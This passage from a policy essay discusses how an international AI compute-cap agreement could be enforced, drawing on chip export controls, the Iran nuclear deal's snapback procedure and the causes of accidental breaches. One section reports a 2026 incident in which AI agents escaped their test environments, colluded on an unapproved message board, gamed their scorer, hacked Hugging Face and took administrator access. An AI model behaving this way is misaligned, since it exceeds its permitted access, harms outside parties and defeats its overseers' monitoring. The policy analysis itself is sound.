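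| A share of economic gains | Depends on the amount | Yes, if paid in instalments | For poorer states | Yes |

Chip-making equipment is probably the most effective benefit to withhold. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the machines need spare parts and regular servicing. Chips are easier to hide, and they keep working for years after delivery, so a ban wouldn't affect a violator that already had enough of them for its next model until it wanted more.

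Cloud computing avoids this problem because a provider can cut off a customer the same day, and the customer keeps no hardware. But a government planning a secret training run would be very unlikely to rent foreign computers for it. The threat of a cutoff would therefore have to deter the government through the harm to the country's ordinary companies.

Companies can close accounts on their models, but determined users find other ways to get access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from its model Claude. Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work.

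Safety research is the worst benefit to withhold. If a state secretly trains a dangerous model, that is the state others would most want to know how to control one, so withholding the research could harm the states that imposed the penalty. Withholding a share of economic gains would be a weak penalty because the states most tempted to race are the leaders, which would be paying into the fund that distributes those gains.

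### What chip export controls show about denial

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan added limits on equipment in 2023. The United States wants to slow a rival and has not offered to lift its controls in return for a limit on AI development. We can therefore learn from the controls how well suppliers can deny chips, but not whether the threat of denial would make a government keep a promise.

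Chinese developers wanted the chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money.

Many chips got through anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Chinese companies could also lawfully rent restricted chips in data centres in other countries. Members of the Montreal Protocol had similar trouble with smuggled CFCs, and in 1997 they agreed to license all imports and exports of the chemicals.

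Leaks on this scale may be tolerable for a policy meant to slow a whole country, but they would be far more serious for a compute cap. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose in about 29 days. If someone brought 140,000 together in one place, they could reach it in five hours.

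The controls have also been expensive for the country that imposes them. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. By August the administration was allowing the sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026, and limited exports to half the volume that the maker sold in the United States. Trade talks also played a part in these decisions, as did an argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But the decisions suggest that a government may find it hard to keep up a ban that costs its own companies money.

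Chinese regulators have limited purchases of the Nvidia chips offered to China, discouraging companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and restricting purchases of the H200 in early 2026. A government that expects to be cut off again has good reason to accept worse chips for a while and build its own industry. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The company reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. Nvidia sells millions of better chips, so China could not quickly replace them all, but each year of domestic growth weakens the threat of a future ban.

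The gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the gap in chips. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one index, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The controls may have kept the gap from closing, but the United States was ahead before they began, and nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them.

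### Who could exclude the United States or China

Only a few governments need to cooperate to keep the most advanced chips from China. American companies design most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan supply essential equipment. If one of these governments stopped cooperating, China could probably obtain at least part of what it lacked.

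The same suppliers could in principle exclude the United States, but they depend on it for defence, and it also has leverage over the supply chain. ASML's most advanced machines, for instance, use light sources made in San Diego. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that the more a state contributes to a shared system, the more its partners lose by shutting it out, and the more likely they are to overlook its violations. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling but had not used its right to retaliate when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. It relied on the United States for more than half of its imports.

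China has more leverage than Antigua because it dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on their export. Within weeks, China and the United States reached a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Because each could hurt the other badly, exclusion looked more like a trade war between equals than a penalty imposed by a community.

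Outcasting would work much better against countries other than the United States and China. If both joined an agreement and persuaded the main suppliers to follow, they could offer chips and cloud computing only to states that accepted the cap. The Montreal Protocol was similar, since its early members included the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. A third country would have few other sources of chips and computing, and the two founders would have a strong interest in stopping developers from moving to places without limits. But this would do little to stop either founder from cheating.

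### Whether anything is left to threaten

Some proposals would withhold computing power to make a breach impossible rather than to punish one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes export controls, production quotas and licences to keep developers from assembling enough computing power for a dangerous training run. Such restrictions have to be in force all the time, but a threat to withdraw a benefit works only if the state receives that benefit while it complies. The United States already withholds some chips from China to slow it down, so it could not threaten to withhold those same chips if China broke an agreement.

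China is not yet in Burma's position, because it could still lose licensed chip sales, foreign cloud services, older chip-making machines and the engineers who maintain them. But each new restriction leaves less to withhold and gives China another reason to do without the rest. Designers could try to make chips revocable after delivery by building in a licence that must be renewed, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit flaws in such a mechanism to restrict another's chips in unexpected ways.

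### Offering access in return for compliance

A state that is already shut out has something to gain from an agreement, and the Montreal Protocol is again an encouraging precedent. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, despite the trade limits and a ten-year grace period. India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, made it clear that they would join only if they received enough financial help. The members then created a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover India and China, and membership rose quickly. The OECD concludes that the fund brought in India and China, after which the trade limits made joining worthwhile for almost every other country.

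The obvious offer to China in an AI agreement would be chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that American export controls, which apply to more than a dozen countries, block harmless uses along with the military ones they target. If inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, the United States could replace sweeping bans with conditional sales, and its companies might earn more. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to verify use, with security features inside the chips or devices attached to them, but they expect that a determined state could get around these methods until engineers make substantial progress.

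The timing of the benefit matters as much as its size. In the ten-round compute-cap game, a state that always complied got 30, while one that cheated and escaped detection for seven rounds got 34. Suppose that a state also receives access worth 1 in each round until it is caught cheating. It now gets 40 by complying and 41 by cheating, so it still cheats. If access is worth 2 a round, it gets 50 by complying and 48 by cheating, so it complies. But if the other states provide all ten rounds' worth of access at the start, a cheating state keeps all of it and still gets 4 more than a compliant one, however much the access is worth.

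Chips are an awkward reward because a country that has them can gain more by cheating. The ozone fund avoided this problem by paying for projects that reduced the use of ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement could partly avoid it by offering supervised cloud computing, access to frontier models for medicine and science, or money. These are easier to cut off than chips and less useful for a secret training run, but a government that wanted its own AI industry would value them less.

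Members must keep paying for an offer as long as it works, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. Offers might also tempt other governments to start large AI projects in the hope of being paid to stop. On the other hand, Barrett warns that states may see harsh trade penalties as illegitimate and retaliate, which they are less likely to do over an offer they can refuse. Once a state relies on the access it receives, the others can also threaten to withdraw it.

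The main difficulty is finding a benefit large enough that the threat of losing it would deter violations. Besides inspecting nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology. In June 1994 its governing board suspended technical assistance to North Korea, which had obstructed inspectors. North Korea announced three days later that it was leaving the agency, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

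## What the return of sanctions on Iran shows about automatic penalties

North Korea lost little by leaving the IAEA in 1994. Iran had much more at stake in 2015, when it accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council agreed that its own sanctions would return almost automatically if one of the parties complained of a serious breach, a procedure known as snapback. Three European governments used it in 2025, which provides some evidence of how an automatic penalty works against a determined state.

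### What the deal exchanged

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal mainly concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent.

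The deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent and limited its stock of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, to 300 kilograms. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that Iran would cut its centrifuges by two-thirds and get rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium. Iran had held enough for ten nuclear weapons and would keep only a fraction of the amount needed for one.

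Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. The UN sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, when the Security Council received the IAEA's confirmation that Iran had taken the required steps (United Nations, 2016). The European Union and the United States also lifted their nuclear sanctions, though the United States kept others over terrorism and human rights.

### How snapback reversed the veto

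The Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. If the deal had simply ended the sanctions on Iran, Russia or China could have blocked new ones after a breach. Western governments would have had good reason to keep the old ones.

Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted on 20 July 2015, solved this problem by changing what the Council would vote on. Any state in the deal could complain that it believed another party was guilty of "significant non-performance", without needing a court or the IAEA to agree. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and if no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted that resolution, the earlier sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining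 state could stop the process by reporting that the parties had resolved the issue.

| | Ordinary procedure | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| **Question before the Council** | Should it impose sanctions? | Should it continue the relief? |
| **If a permanent member vetoes** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| **If the members cannot agree** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Britain, France or the United States could therefore complain, veto the resolution to continue relief and restore the sanctions even if all fourteen other members objected. To limit this power, the Council set it to expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025. It also encouraged the parties to try the deal's own dispute procedure first. Hickey (2020), in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, calculated that sanctions could return in as few as 65 days from the start of a dispute, with 35 days for talks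 between the parties plus the Council's 30 days.

The penalty could apply only to Iran. Iran also had the right to complain to the Council, but doing so would have brought back the sanctions on Iran itself. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could respond only by no longer keeping its own.

### The American exit and Iran's breaches

Until mid-2019 the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within its main limits, with small exceptions. Iran could keep 130 tonnes of heavy water, which is used in some reactors that produce plutonium, and in February 2016 it had 130.9 tonnes. It slightly exceeded the limit again that November. Both times it sent some heavy water abroad and returned below the limit, and nobody called for snapback.

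Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying. He objected that many of its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. The sanctions he reimposed that year also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, and most large European firms left. Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle payments for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction.

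Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them openly. It passed the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment in July 2019, then reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. It described these steps as a reversible response to losing the benefits it had expected. In February 2021 it ended the extra access it had given inspectors under the deal.

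### An attempt by a state that had left

In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback. It argued that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant in the deal, even though Trump had withdrawn from it. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected this argument, and the Council's president took no action. The administration announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but the UN Secretariat did not restore them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

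The American reading had some support in the text, because the resolution listed the participants by name and had no provision for one of them leaving. But few governments would accept that a state could abandon a bargain and still punish another party for breaking it. The penalty was automatic only if other governments, and the officials who kept the sanctions lists, accepted that the complaint came from a state with the right to make it.

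### The European complaint of August 2025

Britain, France and Germany had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. The parties kept extending it, and Iran opened its own dispute over European conduct that July, according to Crowell's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* (2020). Talks in 2021 and 2022 to bring both Iran and the United States back into the deal also failed.

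In June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. American aircraft joined the strikes nine days later. With snapback due to expire in October, the three European governments filed their complaint on 28 August. Their representatives at the UN, Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), submitted it in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*, with these figures from IAEA reports:

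| | Limit in the deal | November 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stock of enriched uranium hexafluoride** | 300 kg | 372 kg | 8,413 kg |
| **Highest enrichment** | 3.67% | 4.5% | 60% |
| **Enrichment at the Fordow site** | None | Restarted | Up to 60% |

Iran's 2025 stock included 409 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's measure, this was enough for more than nine nuclear weapons, though Iran would have had to enrich it further to use it in one of ordinary design.

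The Europeans offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Russia thought this was enough progress, but France replied that Iran still had not disclosed where its most enriched uranium was.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto. Russia and China could have vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions, so holding the vote on continuing relief probably decided the outcome. On 26 September the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month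 extension by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran called the process unlawful. They argued that the Europeans had violated the deal themselves, and the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) also accused them of bypassing the deal's dispute procedure. The resolution's wording supports the Europeans' position, because it required only that a participant believe there had been a serious breach, and it only encouraged the parties to use the dispute procedure. This time the UN put its sanctions lists back online.

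### A penalty that needs other states to apply it

At the September vote on the extension, the Russian representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia could not block the sanctions' legal return, but it could make them harder to enforce.

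The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals and work on ballistic missiles. A committee of Security Council members is supposed to oversee them, with a panel of experts to investigate violations. In a March 2026 debate, the American representative accused Russia and China of blocking the committee's work, according to the UN's summary, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. The committee still had no chair, and the Council never approved the panel members the Secretary-General proposed.

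That September Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to renew the panel for a year, as Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported. Eleven members voted for it. Under snapback, no member could veto the return of sanctions, but renewing the panel required an ordinary resolution, which could be vetoed. France said it might follow the approach used for North Korea, where a group of countries took over monitoring from the UN after a Russian veto, according to the Greek news site Enikos.

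The sanctions still have some use without support from Russia and China. The European Union restored its own bans on Iranian oil and on dealings with major Iranian banks, and other governments can cite the resolutions when they seize illegal arms. But Iran can still deal with Russia and China, two of its most important partners, and the UN has no expert panel to report on what they supply.

Snapback was also a penalty the Council could use only once, so any new sanctions would be subject to the ordinary veto. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the decision.

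### One penalty for every breach

A successful complaint restored all six earlier sanctions resolutions, whether Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent or only refused to explain a missing centrifuge. The Security Council could limit the penalty only by adopting another resolution. Restoring all the sanctions over an extra tonne of heavy water would have been far out of proportion to the violation. It would probably also have ended the deal, because Iran had warned that it would stop honouring its commitments if the sanctions returned.

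The size of the penalty helps to explain why the Europeans waited more than five years after starting the dispute procedure, while Iran's enrichment rose from 4.5 to 60 per cent. They also hoped to bring Washington back into the deal, and the unused threat still gave them some influence over Iran. In October 2023 Britain and the European Union did impose a smaller penalty by keeping some missile and nuclear sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal. Russia and Iran counted this as a European breach, an accusation that might have been avoided if the deal had authorised smaller penalties.

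Each of Iran's steps also went only modestly beyond the last. If a government will impose the full penalty only for a large breach, its rival can often achieve the same result through a series of small ones. Drafters can try to prevent this with responses graded to the size of the breach.

### What happened to the inspections

Iran's conduct after sanctions returned seems to suggest that a government with nothing more to lose has little reason to admit inspectors. The order of events makes this harder to prove. Iran had already restricted inspections in 2021, although The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors still visited its facilities almost daily before the attacks of June 2025.

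The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published, gives the order of events after those attacks. The agency stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July 2025, almost two months before the European complaint, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The largest loss of access therefore came before snapback, and the attacks are the more likely cause.

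The threat of sanctions may have helped to reverse some of this loss, since Iran signed the Cairo agreement during the 30-day period. On 20 November, less than two months after the sanctions returned, Iran declared that agreement over. The IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information that same day, which may also have contributed. Iran's distrust deepened when the United States and Israel began another war against it in February 2026. Because each war followed findings by the IAEA, Iran has accused both countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks.

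By November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. It had never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the previous three months it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's president had said in September that the country would accept verification as part of a wider settlement, but talks with Washington were deadlocked.

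Iran's safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it to admit inspectors, and that agreement remained in force after the 2015 deal ended. Inspections were legally separate from the bargain over sanctions, but this was not enough to protect them.

### How the two schools read the case

A managerialist would emphasize the first three years, when Iran kept to detailed limits under close inspection and the parties settled the heavy-water problem without penalties. The deal began to fail when the United States abandoned it, and the later threats and attacks left outsiders knowing less about Iran's programme. On this reading, patient diplomacy and reliable sanctions relief would have achieved more than another penalty.

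None of the usual managerial causes explains Iran's breaches after 2019. The limits were precise, set in kilograms and percentages, and Iran had shown that it could keep to them. It exceeded them deliberately and said so. Five years of the dispute procedure did not bring Iran back into compliance, perhaps because the procedure could not restore the benefits that Washington had withdrawn.

An enforcement theorist would say that sanctions brought Iran to the negotiating table and that it complied while it had something to lose. As an invented example, suppose that complete sanctions relief was worth 10 to Iran, of which 7 came from the United States, and that exceeding the limits was worth 5. While every party kept its promises, Iran would lose 10 by exceeding the limits and gain only 5. Once the United States had withdrawn its share, Iran had only 3 left to lose, so it would benefit from exceeding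 them. Snapback could therefore lose its deterrent effect without any change to the procedure.

This explains Iran's later conduct well, but it fits less well with the year after the American withdrawal, when Iran kept complying despite losing much of its reward. Iran may have been waiting for Europe to compensate it, as an enforcement theorist would expect, or it may have hoped that its good record would preserve the rest of the agreement. Both schools can accept that penalties deter only if complying lets a state avoid them. They disagree about whether Iran would have kept to the limits if the United States had stayed in the deal, which did not last long enough under its original terms to settle the question.

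### What an AI agreement could borrow

Drafters of an AI agreement could use the reversed vote without the Security Council. For example, a treaty could let a member buy advanced chips only while the other main parties agreed every few months that it was complying. An ally of the violator could not block the penalty by withholding its vote, although it might still sell the chips itself. Resolution 2231 states that the Iran deal sets no precedent, but other states can still choose a similar procedure.

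An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure. The Council had 30 days to consider a complaint, but on the estimate in the previous section, 1,000 H100 chips could complete a training run at the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 29. Iran's enriched uranium took years to accumulate, so the Europeans had time to wait. An AI agreement might need to stop chip deliveries as soon as a party made a credible complaint, then resume them if the suspicion proved wrong. That would make false complaints more harmful, so a single government's belief would be a weak basis for the penalty.

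An agreement on AI would also need to protect inspections. Iran fears that a rival will use an inspector's report to plan sabotage of its nuclear sites, and governments may have the same fear about their data centres. The agreement could store chip records with a neutral body and reward a suspected violator for admitting inspectors even after the penalty had begun. Neither measure would be certain to work during a war.

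Other features of the Iran deal depended on Iran's relative weakness. The Council already had six sanctions resolutions against Iran that it could suspend and restore. It has never had any against the United States or China, and either could veto an attempt to create them. Iran could not retaliate comparably against American sanctions, so American leaders could leave the deal at little immediate economic cost. The United States and Israel could also bomb Iran's facilities, whereas attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed power would risk a much larger war.

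An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore need a penalty that could apply to either side. Each already has restrictions that it could suspend while the other complied, such as American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths. If these returned automatically after a breach, leaving the agreement would hurt each side more than leaving the Iran nuclear deal hurt the United States in 2018. The restrictions might also return after a mistaken accusation.

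The Iranian design fits other countries better than it fits the United States and China. Those two could agree that a third state's access to chips and cloud computing would end unless both voted to continue it. The third state would still need assurance that they would keep supplying it if it complied, since Iran kept to its limits for two years and lost much of its sanctions relief anyway.

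## Which breaches of an AI agreement would be accidental

The Iran deal's main limits were too precise for Iran to exceed them for long by mistake. The parties to an AI agreement would have to count computation, track chips in ordinary offices and govern companies that don't always control their own systems. Ambiguity, incapacity and delay, the three causes of noncompliance that Chayes and Chayes describe, could therefore all lead to innocent breaches, but some duties would be much easier to break by accident than others.

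### What counts as one training run

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a good test for ambiguity because they tried to define their terms precisely. For instance, chips can calculate at different levels of numerical precision, and a developer could lower its computation total by choosing a favorable way to convert between them. The draft prevents this by requiring developers to use whichever of two counting methods gives the higher figure.

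It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This includes fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers' software rewards its successes. Post-training, which is any training after the first stage, has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the main cap.

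The articles that define and limit training don't explain how to add up successive runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then post-trains it ten times, at 9 × 10²² each. Every run is within its limit, but together they use 1.8 × 10²⁴, almost twice the cap on a single run. The company could honestly count eleven runs where a foreign government counts one. Inspectors would at least know about the series, because American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for each run above 10²² FLOP. If the company split the post-training into runs below 10²², those runs wouldn't need approval.

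A company could also exceed the cap because of a hardware fault. The draft counts the operations that the chips actually perform. If a developer planned a run of 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP and had to repeat 5 per cent of it after a hardware failure, the total would be about 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues discuss how inspectors could account for duplicated operations, but the parties would still have to decide whether operations lost to a failure count.

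Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, is harder to classify. Training the smaller model clearly counts, but running the larger one to produce the answers arguably doesn't, because it changes no parameters. The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a model's attempts at tasks may use much more computation than the updates that follow. Elsewhere the draft lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, which suggests a broad reading but doesn't settle how to count the operations.

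The draft mostly does not restrict the use of finished models, even when a developer lets a model reason for a very long time. Scher and colleagues chose this because controls on use would be more invasive. They also judged in August 2025 that using existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. A developer could therefore shift resources from training to use and get a more capable system without breaking the cap.

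### Chips and cloud customers

Chips in the same building can count together towards the draft's limit of 16 undeclared H100s. If two university departments in one building each bought ten H100s without telling the other, the university could have an undeclared cluster without knowing it.

The definition of a cluster also varies between versions of the draft. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text that accompanies a book on superintelligence, defines a cluster by computing capacity alone. Scher and colleagues add a limit on memory, to stop developers from spreading an illegal training run across many small groups of chips. A set of slow chips with a lot of memory could therefore be lawful under the *Tentative Draft* but count as an undeclared cluster under Scher and colleagues' version.

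Cloud computing makes it unclear which government is responsible. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. If the work is restricted research, each government has to prohibit the part that happens on its territory. For large training runs, a government must stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the cap, but the entity could be the customer, the cloud provider or both. The host government would probably learn of the run first, because the inspectors would be at the data centre. Even so, it and the customer's government might each assume that the other had checked the company.

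Chayes and Chayes would recommend answering such questions before anyone trains a model. The draft does this for research by creating an office to tell scientists which projects the agreement restricts. The draft also gives a government accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify what happened.

But another clause requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. This would apply even to honest mistakes, such as that of the company that repeated 5 per cent of its run. A government that discovers an illegal run must also halt and report it, but it might hesitate to report an accident that the agreement treats as an attempt to build superintelligence. Drafters could avoid this by dropping the presumption for runs that a government reports promptly.

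### Agents that left their test environments

A government can plausibly plead incapacity when even the company involved didn't know what its systems were doing, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in training, and later in cybersecurity tests, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. In July, without being told to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

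*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had never approved, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, while others refused.

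OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They had the affected service rebuilt, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

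These dates would matter if governments had to report incidents to each other. If the company had to tell its government within a day of learning about an incident, that day could have been counted from late May, when one team saw part of the problem, or from 20 July, almost eight weeks later. The company and the government might both have missed the earlier deadline without hiding anything.

The attack was unintended, but OpenAI's choices made it more likely. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for public products. It estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running during the tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their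 test environments. This was carelessness, which lies between an accident and a decision to break a rule. Penalties could reduce it, because monitoring and isolation cost money and a company has less reason to skimp on them if failures are expensive.

The incident is less relevant to a compute cap. A large training run takes weeks and a lot of hardware, and managers normally have to budget for it, so a company is much less likely to exceed a cap tenfold by accident than to lose control of an agent. This difference may shrink as agents improve. In July, some agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an agent with such access might eventually start a large computation that nobody had authorised.

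### Whether regulators could supervise the companies

The investigation of the July incident depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Staff from METR and Redwood spent six days at the company at its invitation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A government inspector with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

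According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Under an AI agreement, a quick first inquiry might indicate whether a breach was accidental before other governments decided how to respond.

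The American government can supervise private companies closely when the law lets it. Its nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power station, and meat producers can't slaughter animals without government inspectors present. No comparable federal system covers AI training. Baker and colleagues report that American and Chinese politicians have retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. The lack of supervision is therefore partly a political choice, and an agreement that restrained both countries would remove one reason for it.

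China's leaders have shown that they can stop a powerful company quickly. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Routine supervision has been less reliable. In 2023 Google suspended the app of Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping company, after security researchers found that some versions contained malicious code, which Chinese regulators had apparently missed.

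Local officials may also protect companies that bring their region investment and prestige. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality sensors to improve the readings. The central government has since relied more on its own environmental inspectors, and it could send similar teams to data centres. Beijing might therefore be telling the truth if it said a province had hidden a small cluster from it, but the same claim about a leading Chinese AI company would be much harder to believe.

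Smaller clusters are harder to find in any country. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The earlier estimate for 1,000 chips implies that 100 chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about ten months. So a government could honestly fail to notice a company that was slowly breaking the limit.

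The draft leaves it unclear whether such a government would itself be in breach. One article requires it to prohibit and prevent development towards superintelligence, and "prevent" suggests that the government is responsible for the result. Another requires it not to permit training above the limits, so a government that had passed a strict law and enforced it conscientiously could argue that it had never permitted the run. Chayes and Chayes would probably accept this defence, as they did for governments that regulated pollution properly and still missed their targets.

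### Deadlines and a cap that loosens

Some delays would be the ordinary kind that managerialists expect. The draft gives governments 120 days to locate all their larger groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues think that governments could find the big data centres within days or weeks, but that moving smaller groups might take longer because somebody would have to build space for them. A government that had declared all its chips by the deadline but moved only most of them would need more time, and other governments could check its progress.

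The cap itself, by contrast, becomes less effective even if everyone complies. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. After two years, the same cap would permit the equivalent of 9 times as much computation. If the improvement were sixfold a year, it would permit 36 times as much.

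| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | Equivalent of the original cap after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.8 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| 3-fold | 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| 6-fold | 6 times | 36 times | 1,296 times |

The true rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation required halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months, equivalent to yearly improvements of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. They studied how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so their figure may not describe newer methods such as reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Some later estimates of the rate are higher. But some improvements save more computation in large runs than in small ones, so progress under a low cap might be slower.

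Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it could make a cap obsolete with little warning.

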